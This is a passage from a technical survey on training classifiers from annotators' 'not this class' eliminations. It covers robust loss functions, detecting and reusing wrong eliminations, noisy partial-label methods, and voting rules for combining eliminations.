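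Before the symmetric condition was used to handle errors, Ishida and colleagues needed a version of it in 2017 to learn even from error-free eliminations. They used losses such as the sigmoid loss, which depends on the difference z between two classes' scores and satisfies ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 1. The sum of this loss over all pairs of classes is constant, so their pairwise method also has the tolerance derived above. Their later method dropped the condition to allow cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, and lost that tolerance as a result.

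### The price of a gentle loss

Protecting a network from wrong labels in this way also slows its recovery from its own mistakes. Suppose a network gives "truck" 90 percent for a photograph of a ship, and an annotator correctly says "not a truck". The negative loss pushes the score for "truck" down with a strength of 0.9, but minimising p does so with a strength of only 0.09. A loss function cannot distinguish, from a single label, a confident mistake from a confident right answer that an annotator wrongly ruled out, so if it corrects the second weakly, it also corrects the first weakly.

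This problem first appeared in research on ordinary labels. Kim, Yim and colleagues point out that mean absolute error can lower the accuracy of neural networks despite its proven robustness. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes slow convergence as a known weakness of robust losses, and lists combining them with faster losses such as cross-entropy as one remedy. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) builds two families of losses from simple functions of one variable and tests them on both artificial and real errors. Both papers deal with ordinary labels. Eliminations provide a much weaker signal to begin with, so slow learning does more harm when training on them.

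### Robust losses for noisy eliminations

*Learning from Noisy Complementary Labels with Robust Loss Functions* (Ishiguro, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2022) derives conditions on the loss function under which wrong eliminations do not affect what a classifier learns. Wang and colleagues describe these as a weighted symmetric condition and a relaxed form of it, and say they also protect against errors in the estimated transition matrix. In Ishiguro and colleagues' experiments on standard benchmarks with noisy eliminations, losses that met the conditions gave significantly better classifiers.

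For evenly spread errors, it is easy to see why symmetry protects against a badly estimated matrix. If the assumed error rate is h, backward correction of a symmetric loss simplifies to

a constant − (K − 1)/(1 − Kh) × ℓ(c).

A wrong h changes only the constant and the scale, so the best classifier stays the same for any h below 1/K. This does not hold for cross-entropy, because its sum over all classes is not constant.

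Weights could also partly correct for annotators' habits. If workers say "not an aeroplane" twice as often as "not a frog" whatever the photograph shows, counting the first label half as much would balance the two. But crowdworkers' preferences depend on the photograph, so one weight per class cannot remove the whole pattern.

### What happened with human labels

Wang and colleagues tested five losses from this work: mean absolute error, a weighted version, generalised cross-entropy, and two others they call CCE and SL. They trained both on evenly spread ten-class eliminations with artificial errors and on the workers' eliminations. The last column is calculated from the differences they report.

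| Loss | Artificial errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 41.3% | 18.3% |
| Weighted mean absolute error | 37.6% | 15.4% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 35.0% | 16.3% |
| CCE | 32.3% | 18.9% |
| SL | 30.0% | 17.7% |
| Negative loss | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Pairwise sigmoid loss | 19.6% | 24.4% |

Mean absolute error was the most accurate method on artificial errors, but only by 3.6 points, and it was far below the 57 to 59 percent it reached on error-free labels. On human errors it lost more than half of its accuracy, while the negative loss lost 2 points. In other runs on the human labels, mean absolute error reached 16 to 20 percent, depending partly on when training stopped. With twenty classes, no robust loss did much better than guessing on either kind of error.

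The comparison is fair only if the artificial errors were as common as the human ones, and the paper's description is unclear on this. It gives the diagonal entries of the artificial matrix as 3.93%/10. Taken literally, that is an error rate of 0.39 percent for each class, a tenth of the workers' rate. But each entry could instead be a class's share of all labels, in which case the ten entries add up to the workers' 3.93 percent.

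The accuracies support the second reading. The negative loss reached 63.8 percent accuracy on error-free labels and 37.8 percent on labels with artificial errors. An error rate of 0.39 percent should not lower accuracy by 26 points, since Mai, Lin and Nguyen found that even a 2 percent rate lowered it by only about 14. The artificial labels were therefore probably about as noisy as the human ones, and a difference in error rates does not explain the collapse.

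### Why the robust losses may have failed

Slow learning is a poor explanation for the ten-class result. With mean absolute error, the same network and procedure reached 59.4 percent on labels without errors and 41.3 percent on labels with artificial errors, so a network trained with this loss can learn from such photographs. Slow learning may explain more on other collections. On the small twenty-class MicroImageNet, mean absolute error reached 6.4 percent on error-free labels, compared with 13.0 percent for the negative loss.

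Errors that depend on the individual photograph are another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues tested for this by redrawing labels from the measured matrix and found little effect, but they did not include the robust losses.

The workers' uneven choices could seriously harm a loss like this. Minimising the average probability of the eliminated classes makes the network put all its confidence in the class that annotators rule out least often. That is the true class if errors are evenly spread and below the threshold. In the earlier example, annotators who see a cat rule out "cat" more often than "dog", so mean absolute error without a matrix is lowest when the network calls every cat a dog. With the negative loss, the network would at least divide its confidence between the two.

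Wang and colleagues also found that evenly spread artificial errors approximate human ones well, which seems to contradict this explanation. But the comparison they plot is for forward correction, and the result may not hold for a loss that is more sensitive to uneven choices. Mai, Chiang and colleagues report an imbalance ratio of 1.6 for the workers, which also suggests fairly mild preferences. But this ratio averages over all photographs, so preferences within a single true class could be much stronger.

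The way the losses were run may also have contributed to their poor results on human labels. Wang and colleagues gave all five the measured transition matrix and used gradient ascent, which suggests that the matrix entered through its inverse. The inverse is harmless for artificial labels, whose matrix is even, but the matrix for human labels is uneven, and backward correction also lost accuracy on them when it received the measured matrix. Accuracy with the five losses was 12 to 23 points lower on human errors than on artificial ones, while methods that did not use the measured matrix changed by less than 5 points in either direction. The pairwise sigmoid loss, which meets the symmetric condition, did better on human errors than on artificial ones, so symmetry alone is unlikely to be the cause.

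This is probably the best explanation available, but it is incomplete because backward correction with the same measured matrix still reached 30.2 percent, well above any of the five. Training with mean absolute error on the human labels, but with the even matrix, would show how much of the damage comes from the inverse.

### When the best classifier is out of reach

Even a loss with the right target may not help much, because the theory describes the best classifier with unlimited data, while a real network can memorise its labels. The exponential loss replaces the negative loss's −log(1 − p) with eᵖ, which never exceeds 2.72. At the CLCIFAR10 error rate, with evenly spread errors, its expected value is lowest when the classifier is almost exactly 100 percent confident in the true class, compared with 65 percent for the negative loss. Yet in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the exponential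 loss reached 35.2 percent accuracy on the human ten-class labels, and the negative loss reached 34.8 percent.

Recent work on eliminations has moved towards removing errors before training. In 2026 Mai, Lin and Nguyen tested their cleaning method with six training objectives, including forward correction and the exponential loss but none of Ishiguro and colleagues' robust losses. Cleaning improved results with all six on the human CIFAR labels, by far more than any change of loss had.

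Neither family of losses can correct for a blind spot. For the small fishing boats in the earlier example, with 30 percent wrong eliminations, the multiplier in the symmetric derivation is (1 − 10 × 0.3)/9, or −0.22, so a robust loss rewards a network for avoiding "ship". Forward correction also fails. Its single row for all ships predicts far fewer "not a ship" labels than these boats receive, so a network that can recognise fishing boats will fit the labels better by classifying them as something else.

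## Finding wrong eliminations and turning them into correct labels

A loss function applies the same rule to every "not a ship" label, right or wrong. To clean the labels, a collector has to find the wrong ones individually, which requires a second source of information about each item. The collector can then delete each wrong label or replace it with a correct ordinary label, since an item wrongly labeled "not a ship" must be a ship.

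### Testing a single label

The simplest test uses a classifier that was not trained on the eliminations. It predicts a class for each photograph, and the collector flags every elimination of the predicted class.

In *CAVA*, Mai, Lin and Nguyen derive the precision of this test, meaning the share of flagged eliminations that really are wrong. They assume that valid eliminations are evenly spread and that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. Let e be the classifier's error rate. A wrong elimination names the true class, so the test flags it whenever the classifier is right. This happens on a share η(1 − e) of all items. The test flags a valid elimination only if the classifier is wrong and its answer happens to be the eliminated class, which is one of K − 1 wrong classes. This happens on a share (1 − η)e/(K − 1). The precision is therefore

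η(1 − e) / (η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e/(K − 1)).

Suppose that 2,000 of 50,000 ten-class eliminations are wrong and that the classifier misclassifies 10 percent of the photographs. The test flags 1,800 of the wrong eliminations, a recall of 90 percent. The classifier also misclassifies 4,800 photographs with valid eliminations. Its answer matches the eliminated class in one in nine of these cases, so the test wrongly flags about 533 valid eliminations. Of the 2,333 flagged eliminations, 77 percent are wrong. Deleting all the flagged labels lowers the elimination error rate from 4 to 0.4 percent.

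The factor 1/(K − 1) makes a mediocre classifier good enough. With ordinary labels, the equivalent test flags every label that differs from the prediction, so all 4,800 misclassified photographs would cause false alarms and the precision would be about 29 percent.

Wrong eliminations are harder to find when they are rare. When the classifier's error rate e equals the rate of wrong eliminations η, the formula gives a precision of (K − 1)/K, or 90 percent with ten classes. LLaVA ruled out the true class in only 0.24 percent of its eliminations on the ten CIFAR classes, so a classifier would need to be 99.76 percent accurate to flag the wrong ones with 90 percent precision. If the classifier had a 10 percent error rate, about five in six of its flags would be false.

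CAVA bases its predictions on 2,000 validation photographs whose true classes are known. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to match one collection with another that has the lowest total penalty. The penalty for matching two photographs is higher if they look different, and higher still if the class named in the elimination differs from the validation photograph's class. CAVA flags a training photograph's label if the penalty is lower under the eliminated class than under any other class. Mai, Lin and Nguyen proved that this happens exactly when the eliminated class is the most likely one according to the matching, whatever the error rate. The collector therefore doesn't have to know η to decide how many labels to flag.

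### Why tools for ordinary labels fail

Most existing tools for finding bad training data treat "not a ship" as if it meant "ship". Mai, Lin and Nguyen tested four of these tools. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random valid elimination as more trustworthy than a random wrong one. A perfect method scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a method that ranks everything backwards scores 0.

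| Method | 10 classes, 25% artificial errors | 10 classes, 5% artificial errors | CLCIFAR10 (human) | CLCIFAR20 (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TW-LAVA | 0.995 | 0.041 | 0.072 | 0.156 |
| Data-OOB | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.869 |
| Small-loss selection | 0.217 | 0.614 | 0.787 | 0.603 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| CAVA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

TW-LAVA, an optimal transport method, compares the whole group labelled "not a ship" with validation photographs of ships. This helps only if the group contains more ships than average. The method therefore works when the share of ships in the group is above the chance threshold, 1/K. At the threshold it does no better than guessing, and when the share is lower, it ranks labels backwards.

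Data-OOB instead fails above the threshold. It trains many small classifiers on random samples of the eliminations and rates a label as unreliable if the classifiers that did not train on it give it a low probability. Below the threshold, few ships have the label "not a ship", so the wrong labels stand out. Above it, "not a ship" is the most common label on ships, so Data-OOB rates it as the most reliable. Small-loss selection trains a network on the eliminations and treats the labels with the lowest loss as correct. Its ratings also reverse above the threshold, but it separates correct labels from wrong ones less clearly.

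KNN-Shapley gives higher scores to labels that match those of similar validation photographs. A wrong elimination always names the true class, so it matches them, and the method ranks wrong eliminations above correct ones at every error rate. Because this error is so consistent, a collector could reverse the ranking and get a good detector of wrong eliminations.

Data-OOB is a serious alternative to CAVA for labels made by people, since all human error rates measured so far are below the 10 percent threshold. With 5 percent artificial errors, a classifier trained after Data-OOB removed suspicious labels reached 82.0 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for CAVA. With 10 percent errors, accuracy was 11.0 percent with Data-OOB and 81.4 percent with CAVA. Data-OOB also requires the collector to decide how many labels to remove, while CAVA's test determines this number automatically.

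The reversal is exact only when eliminations are evenly spread. When Mai, Lin and Nguyen described the photographs with features from a different network, TW-LAVA scored 0.758 on CLCIFAR10 and 0.621 on CLCIFAR20. Both scores are better than guessing, even though both error rates are below the threshold.

### Cleaning the workers' labels

On CLCIFAR10, CAVA flagged 1,990 of the 50,000 labels, with precision and recall both about 99.7 percent. On CLCIFAR20, it flagged 1,062, with 96 percent precision and 88 percent recall.

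Mai, Lin and Nguyen then either removed the flagged labels or reused them as ordinary labels. In the second case, half of the total loss came from the flagged labels and half from the remaining eliminations. They used the validation photographs only to find the errors, not to train the classifier.

| Human eliminations | Accuracy without cleaning | Flagged labels removed | Flagged labels reused |
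|---|---|---|---|
| CLCIFAR10 | 42.4% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| CLCIFAR20 | 7.7% | 10.3% | 48.9% |
| CLMicroImageNet10 | 14.9% | 27.4% | 52.3% |
| CLMicroImageNet20 | 4.6% | 9.6% | 36.1% |

With twenty classes, removing the wrong eliminations hardly helped, because the network learns little even from valid ones. Most of the gain came from converting about a thousand of the wrong eliminations into ordinary labels.

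Reuse can make careless annotators more valuable than careful ones, because each mistake that is found gives the network another correct label. With artificial errors on the ten CIFAR classes, accuracy after reuse rose from 84.5 percent at an error rate of 2 percent to 86.5 at 5 percent, 89.0 at 10 percent and 91.6 at 25 percent.

### How much depends on the features

Mai, Lin and Nguyen call these results an upper bound because they depend on true labels, and a collector who had those labels would not need eliminations. CAVA compares photographs by their features, the numbers that a neural network computes to describe an image. The network used for these results had been trained on the true labels of the same 50,000 photographs, and classified 99.87 percent of them correctly. The paper repeats the experiments with two other sets of features, one from CLIP, a widely used model trained on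 images and text, and the other from a small network trained only on the 2,000 validation photographs.

| Features | CLCIFAR10: precision / recall | Accuracy, removed / reused | CLCIFAR20: precision / recall | Accuracy, removed / reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true labels | 99.7% / 99.7% | 80.0% / 85.7% | 96.0% / 87.9% | 10.3% / 48.9% |
| CLIP | 87.1% / 86.4% | 77.9% / 81.8% | 75.4% / 59.6% | 8.5% / 41.7% |
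| Validation photographs only | 52.9% / 66.6% | 73.9% / 72.5% | 28.7% / 32.6% | 8.6% / 34.1% |

Even the weakest features raised accuracy on CLCIFAR10 by about 30 points. But a developer could instead train directly on the validation photographs, which have ordinary labels. Mai, Lin and Nguyen found that this gives 71.5 percent accuracy with ten classes and 43.1 percent with twenty. Training on 50,000 cleaned human eliminations, with features from the validation photographs only, was about 2 points more accurate than training on the 2,000 ordinary labels with ten classes, and 9 points less accurate with twenty. Training on both might do better than either, but the experiments did not test this.

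Good features greatly reduce the number of true answers needed. With CLIP features and 25 percent artificial errors on ten classes, reusing the flagged labels gave 82.9 percent accuracy with 50 validation photographs and 87.9 percent with 2,000. Measuring η precisely enough to correct an accuracy estimate can take tens of thousands of true answers.

Optimal transport was unnecessary for detection. When Mai, Lin and Nguyen replaced it with a plain classifier that compares each photograph with the validation set, the detection score changed by no more than 0.006. The classifier did better when some classes were rarer in the validation set than in the training data (0.985 compared with 0.920), because optimal transport forces the two collections to match in full. A collector can therefore use any good classifier for the test.

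### Removing a label or reusing it

A false flag does little harm if the collector removes the label, since only one valid elimination among tens of thousands is lost. If the collector instead reuses the ruled-out class as the correct answer, a photograph of a cat validly labelled "not a dog" becomes an example of a dog. Mai, Lin and Nguyen proved a limit on the resulting damage that includes a term proportional to the share of false flags, and this term does not shrink as the data grow. They recommend reusing flagged labels only when precision is high, and removing them otherwise.

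Their results with the weakest features partly support this. On CLCIFAR10, where 47 percent of the flags were false, reuse lowered accuracy from 73.9 to 72.5 percent. On CLCIFAR20, 71 percent of the flags were false, yet reuse raised accuracy from 8.6 to 34.1 percent. Ordinary labels with twenty classes remain informative until about 95 percent of them are wrong, and without reuse the network learned almost nothing from the eliminations.

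Removing too many labels is also harmful. When CAVA removed the most suspicious 5 percent of the CLCIFAR10 labels, it caught all the errors, and accuracy was 80.5 percent. Removing 10 percent lowered accuracy to 65.8 percent. The additional labels it removed were valid and ruled out classes that resembled the photograph, such as "not a dog" for a photograph of a cat. Such labels are rare and especially useful.

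A collector who doesn't know the true labels can estimate the precision from the formula. The classifier's error rate, e, comes from predicting each validation photograph using the others, and η comes from the share of labels flagged. With CLIP features, this estimate was within 1.5 points for artificial errors but far too low for human labels. It gave 72 percent instead of 87 for CLCIFAR10 and 19 instead of 75 for CLCIFAR20. The formula overestimates the number of false flags because the classifier tends to confuse similar classes, which people seldom rule out. An estimate that is too low is at least cautious, but the same calculation put η for CLCIFAR20 at 0.5 percent instead of 2.3, so it can't replace an audit with gold items.

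### Putting an excluded option back

When an item has several eliminations, the collector can restore one excluded option and keep the other eliminations. (With a single elimination, restoring the option leaves all K candidates, which is the same as deleting the label.)

Some training methods prevent wrong eliminations from being corrected. *Complementary Label Learning with Positive Label Guessing and Negative Label Enhancement* (Li, Li and Jia, 2025) lets a network guess the true class but accepts the guess only if it is confident, stable over several rounds of training and not among the eliminated classes. If a ship is labelled "not a ship", the correct guess always fails the last condition. The method also gives less certain items extra eliminations copied from similar items, which could spread the mistake.

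Research on *partial-label learning* usually assumes that the candidate set contains the true class. *Noisy partial-label learning* drops that assumption. Its experiments typically use computer-generated candidate sets, in which each wrong class stays with some probability and a chosen share of the sets loses the true class. For example, if each of nine wrong classes stays with a probability of 30 percent, an average item has 6.3 eliminations. If 30 percent of the sets lack the true class, about 4.8 percent of the eliminations are wrong, which is close to the workers' rate in CLImage.

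Lian, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *IRNet*, give a clear procedure for putting the truth back:

1. Train a network in the usual way, trusting every candidate set, until its accuracy on validation data stops improving.
2. For each item, compare the most likely class inside the candidate set with the most likely class outside it. Flag the item if the outside class leads by more than a chosen margin.
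3. Repeat the comparison on several altered copies of the image. Continue only if every copy passes and points to the same outside class.
4. Add that class to the candidate set, and go on training.

In their example, three annotators labelled a donkey "horse", "mule" and "deer". If the network gives "donkey" 60 percent and "mule" 25 percent, and its predictions on the altered copies agree, "donkey" joins the three candidates. A false correction does less damage here than in CAVA's reuse, because it only adds a candidate without treating it as the answer.

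In a pilot with ten classes, 30 percent of the sets lacked the true class. For up to 79 percent of the affected items, the most likely class outside the set was the true one, compared with 16 percent for a random choice. Both detection and correction got worse later in training, as the network began to memorise the faulty sets, so Lian and colleagues need validation data to choose when to make the first correction.

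A mistaken correction can also mislead later rounds. *ALIM* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) avoids permanent corrections by giving excluded options a reduced weight, λ, between 0 and 1. It multiplies the network's probability for each excluded option by λ, leaves the candidates' probabilities unchanged, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 0.3, the 60 percent for "donkey" counts as 18, so "mule" still leads with 25. If λ is 0.5, it counts as 30, and "donkey" leads. The original candidate set is kept, so a later round can reverse the decision. λ can be set by trial and error or from an estimate of how many candidate sets lack the correct label.

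PALS, the method in *Pseudo-labelling meets Label Smoothing for Noisy Partial Label Learning* (Saravanan, Manwani and Gandhi, 2024), uses the neighbours of each image instead. Each of the 15 most similar images counts as a vote for the classes in its own candidate set. PALS trains a network on the most reliable results. If the network is confident enough in its top class for an image, PALS adds that class to the image's original candidate set for the next round. *PiCO+* (2022) extends PiCO, which assumes every candidate set contains the correct class and picks the candidate whose typical example is closest to the image. According to Saravanan and colleagues, PiCO+ uses similar distances to select the images whose candidate sets seem likely to contain the correct class.

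Xu and colleagues found that much of the reported progress came from adding Mixup, the blending technique described earlier. Without it, the methods compare as follows on the ten CIFAR classes when each wrong class stays in the set half the time and 30 percent of the sets lack the truth:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PiCO | 68.8% |
| PiCO+ | 84.1% |
| IRNet | 86.2% |
| ALIM | 89.8% |
| PALS | 92.1% |

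The order changes with labels from people. Saravanan and colleagues built candidate sets from expert annotations of plants (Treeversity), the sea floor (Benthic) and plankton. They also tested DivideMix, a method for ordinary wrong labels:

| Method | Annotators | Treeversity | Benthic | Plankton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiCO | 10 | 84.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| ALIM | 3 | 82.6% | 49.2% | 23.8% |
| PALS | 3 | 80.5% | 76.5% | 90.2% |
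| DivideMix | 3 | 76.4% | 71.5% | 92.0% |

Candidate sets that lack the correct label cannot explain the low scores on the underwater images, because PiCO failed there even with ten annotators, when almost every set included the correct label. PALS also used the number of annotators who chose each class, which may account for part of its lead. It still did slightly worse than DivideMix on plankton.

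### When the classifier shares the annotators' mistakes

All these methods depend on a classifier that recognises what the annotators missed. In the earlier example, doctors wrongly ruled out heart attacks in 40 of 1,000 patients. If the hospital checked the eliminations with System X, which recognises 36 of the 40, it would get about 47 flags, and 36 would be right. System Y, which misses the same heart attacks as the doctors, would produce about 18 flags, all false, although the precision formula predicts 60 percent for a system with its accuracy. With so few flags, the doctors would also appear to have made almost no mistakes. If the hospital used the flags as new labels, it would add 18 wrong diagnoses to its records and correct none.

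In the CIFAR experiments, people's and classifiers' difficulties overlapped only slightly. With ten classes, Mai, Lin and Nguyen used CLIP features to find 88 percent of randomly placed errors and 86 percent of the workers' errors. With twenty classes, they found 66 and 60 percent. An unclear photograph can mislead both people and classifiers. In one of their examples, a wrong "not a bridge" label was missed because the photograph showed mostly a forest stream.

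The overlap could be much larger when an AI model makes the labels. In *Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models as Noisy Partial Annotators*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to produce candidate sets, which contain CLIP's systematic errors. They trained two networks to correct each other's labels and report that this worked better than the methods they compared it with. The two networks can filter out each other's random errors, but both learn from CLIP's labels and may pick up the same systematic errors.

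The check is also harder for exam-style questions. A classifier can learn what ships look like, but "option B" means something different in every question, so the check needs another AI system that can answer the questions, and this must not be the system under test. When a system's answer matches the eliminated option, the accuracy estimator counts the match as the system's error, but the flagging test counts it as the annotator's. If the system under test did the flagging, deleting every match would therefore raise its estimated accuracy to 100 percent, and would also raise the estimates for other systems that make similar errors.

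A collector can instead send the flagged items to a new expert. If System X does the checking, the hospital would review 47 patients instead of 1,000 to find 36 of the 40 errors. The new expert should have information that the first doctors lacked, such as a later blood test, because a colleague with the same training may rule out the heart attack again.

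## Combining eliminations by intersection and by voting

A collector with several eliminations for the same item can combine them by counting the rejections of each option, without knowing anything about the individual annotators. This works well when annotators make different mistakes, but the result depends heavily on how many rejections it takes to remove an option.

### Keeping only what nobody eliminated

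Under *intersection*, the collector keeps only the options that no annotator has eliminated. If m annotators each judge the true answer and independently reject it with probability β, the miss rate, it survives with probability

(1 − β)ᵐ.

With five annotators and a miss rate of 5 percent, the true answer survives intersection with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. The group therefore loses it on about 23 percent of items, compared with 5 percent for a single annotator. Adding annotators increases the loss, because each one might reject the true answer and no one else can restore it. The last column of the table assumes that each annotator rejects any given wrong option 70 percent of the time.

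| Annotators | True answer survives | A given wrong option survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 60% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 36% | under 0.001% |

Intersection removes nearly all the wrong options within three to five annotators. Any annotators added after that mostly remove correct answers.

Since exactly one option is true, an empty candidate set proves that at least one annotator eliminated the true answer, though not which one. With five annotators and four options, about 22 percent of the sets would be empty. Nearly every loss of the true answer would be detected this way, because together these annotators almost always remove all three wrong options too. If each annotator rejected each wrong option only 30 percent of the time, at least one wrong option would survive in 42 percent of the cases where the true answer was lost. Those sets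 would not be empty, so the errors would go undetected.

The share of empty sets also gives a lower limit on the miss rate, without any gold items. A set is empty only if at least one annotator ruled out the correct answer, so if 22.5 of every 100 sets are empty, the annotators made at least 22.5 wrong eliminations. Five annotators had 500 chances to make one, so their average miss rate is at least 4.5 percent, whether or not their mistakes are independent.

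### How many rejections it should take

The collector can require two or more rejections, instead of one, before removing an option. The table below compares the possible thresholds for the same five annotators and four options. The last column also assumes that an annotator's mistakes on different options are independent.

| Rejections needed | True answer lost | A given wrong option kept | Only the true answer left |
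|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intersection) | 23% | 0.2% | 77% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 89% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.1% | 16% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 47% | 15% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.00003% | 83% | 0.5% |

A majority rule almost never eliminates the true answer, but it keeps each wrong option about 16 percent of the time. Requiring two rejections to eliminate an option is a better compromise here.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule makes the fewest errors when two answers are equally likely beforehand and all voters are right equally often. Neither condition holds here. Only one option in four is true, and these annotators reject the true answer 5 percent of the time but accept a false one 30 percent of the time, so a rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance.

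The collector can find the right threshold by working out the odds that an option is true. The odds start at 1 to 3. Each rejection divides them by 14 (0.70/0.05), and each acceptance multiplies them by about 3.2 (0.95/0.30). After one rejection and four acceptances, the odds are 2.4 to 1 in favour of the option, so the collector should keep it. After two rejections and three acceptances, the option has about a 5 percent chance of being true.

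Whether 5 percent is low enough depends on how much worse it is to lose the true answer than to keep a wrong one. Two rejections are the right threshold if losing the true answer is up to about 18 times as bad. If it is worse than that, as it may be when the true answer is a heart attack, the collector should require a third rejection. The collector has to estimate the two rejection rates from gold items, but the estimates need not be very precise, because the threshold is a whole number.

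With a suitable threshold, adding annotators reduces both kinds of error. If 15 annotators judge each option and the collector removes an option after five rejections, the collector loses the true answer in 0.06 percent of cases and keeps a given wrong option in 0.07 percent. On average, the true answer gets fewer than one rejection and a wrong option gets more than ten, so the threshold of five is far from both averages.

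### Choosing the option with the fewest eliminations

A collector who needs a single answer can skip the threshold and choose the option with the fewest eliminations, breaking ties at random. In the example with five annotators, this gives the right answer about 98 percent of the time.

The rule also works when each annotator eliminates only one option. Suppose that n annotators choose independently, that each names the true answer with probability η, the elimination error rate, and that the valid eliminations are evenly spread. If v of them eliminated a certain option, the probability of getting these eliminations if that option is true is

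ηᵛ × ((1 − η)/(K − 1))ⁿ⁻ᵛ.

The *maximum-likelihood* answer is the option for which this probability is highest. Dividing by ((1 − η)/(K − 1))ⁿ, which is the same for every option, leaves

( (K − 1)η / (1 − η) )ᵛ.

If η < 1/K, then (K − 1)η < 1 − η and the number in the outer brackets is below 1. Each further elimination then makes an option less likely to be correct, so the best choice is the option with the fewest eliminations. If η = 1/K, all options are equally likely, and if η > 1/K, the best choice is the option with the most eliminations. The collector therefore only needs to know whether η is above or below the chance threshold of 1/K.

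For example, suppose that η is 5 percent and that ten annotators eliminate the first of four options once, the second twice, the third three times and the fourth four times. The bracket is then 0.158, and if all four options were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities of being correct are now 84, 13, 2 and 0.3 percent. Intersection would have removed all four, because each was eliminated at least once.

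Choosing the correct class reliably takes many annotators when each rules out only one class. Wang and colleagues collected three eliminations per photograph, which leaves at least seven of the ten classes with none. Choosing among those at random would be right about 12 percent of the time. At the CLCIFAR10 error rate, and with evenly spread choices, being right 95 percent of the time would take roughly 200 eliminations per photograph, compared with about 40 if none were wrong.

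### What voting theory proves about the rule

In elections, this rule is called *anti-plurality* or *veto*: each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) proved that every rule that gives points for positions in a ranking finds the most likely correct answer under some pattern of independent voter errors. The veto rule is one of these, since it gives one point for every position except the last.

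In the pattern they construct for it, a voter is half as likely to rank the correct answer last as to rank any given wrong answer last. With ten options, about 5 percent of voters veto the correct answer, which is within the range of error rates for CLImage.

They also give a simple test that every maximum-likelihood rule for independent votes must pass. If the rule chooses the same winner from each of two batches of votes, it must choose that winner when the batches are combined. Counting eliminations passes because an option with the fewest eliminations in each batch also has the fewest in total.

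Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, proved that the even spread is not necessary. In their model, the options have a true order from best to worst, and voters may veto some positions in it more often than others. The option with the fewest vetoes is still the most likely to be the best, as long as voters veto the best option less often than any other. But the chance of a veto must depend only on an option's position in the order, not on which option it is. This condition fails for the CLImage workers, who preferred to rule out familiar words, and in the earlier example where annotators label photographs of cats "not a cat" more often than "not a dog". In the cat example, the rule would choose "dog", and more votes would make that error more certain.

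### When annotators eliminate several options

An annotator who eliminates some options approves of the rest. Choosing the option with the fewest eliminations is therefore the same as *approval voting*, in which the option with the most approvals wins. If annotators judge each option independently and all have the same error rates, this option is the maximum-likelihood answer whenever they reject a wrong option more often than the true one.

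If each annotator compares the options with one another, which options are approved together can be informative, and the count discards this information. Procaccia and Shah give an example in which five voters each approve two of four options: b and c, b and c again, a and d, a and b, and a and c. Options a, b and c have three approvals each, but under three of the five models of error they studied, b and c are each more likely than a to be the best. In their experiments with real data, approval voting was usually about as accurate as the full calculation.

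Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, suggest giving more weight to annotators who approve fewer options, since they probably know more. They tested this on Shah and colleagues' Mechanical Turk data from animal, texture and language tasks. Options from shorter lists were more likely to be correct, by more than the shorter length alone would explain. Weighting each approval by one divided by the number of options approved was slightly more accurate than plain counting, especially with few annotators. Weights that fell more steeply as the number of approvals rose did clearly better on animals and languages but not on textures.

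For eliminations, these weights give the most influence to annotators who rule out the most options. Allouche and colleagues warn that the method can fail if many non-experts are overconfident while the experts are unsure. The steeper weights also assume that an annotator rejects the true answer as often as they accept a given wrong one. With six options, that assumption gives a negative weight to anyone who eliminates only two, so a cautious specialist who keeps the correct answer among the remaining four would reduce its support.

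### Guarantees when only a few answers are false

All these rules work on average, but a collector may want certainty. Mathematicians have studied that problem as a guessing game in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it, knowing that a limited number of answers may be false. Pelc (2002) reports in *Searching games with errors* that Alfréd Rényi described such a game in 1961, with medical diagnosis among its uses. Stanislaw Ulam later proposed it independently, asking how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the other player may lie once or twice.

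If at most L answers are false, the questioner can drop an option only after L + 1 answers have contradicted it, because L contradicting answers could all be false. Intersection is the case L = 0, which assumes that every answer is true.

Elwyn Berlekamp proved a lower limit on the number of questions. For a fixed strategy, each option combined with each possible placement of the false answers produces one sequence of yeses and noes. Two options must never produce the same sequence, or the questioner could not tell them apart. With n questions there are 2ⁿ sequences, and if at most one answer is false, each option needs n + 1 of them: one with no false answer and one for each place where it could occur. For K options this requires

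K(n + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ.

With two false answers, each option needs another n(n − 1)/2 sequences, and so on. Pelc proved that this minimum is always enough for one false answer and an even number of options. For a million options, the minimum is 25 questions, compared with 20 if all answers are true. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) gives a simple strategy that achieves 25. Two false answers raise the number to 29, and three raise it to 33. As the number of false answers grows, each further one adds about three questions.

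These numbers apply when the questioner can ask about any set of options, as in the procedure Feng and colleagues describe. Asking about one option at a time can take much longer. If every answer is "no", each counts against only one option, so it takes at least (K − 1)(L + 1) answers to leave a single candidate.

| Options (K) | Any set, no false answers | Any set, at most one false | One option at a time, at most one false |
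|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 | at least 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | at least 18 |
| 100 | 7 | 11 | at least 198 |

Specialists who can judge only their own field cannot answer questions about arbitrary sets, so a collector who depends on them needs the longer procedure.

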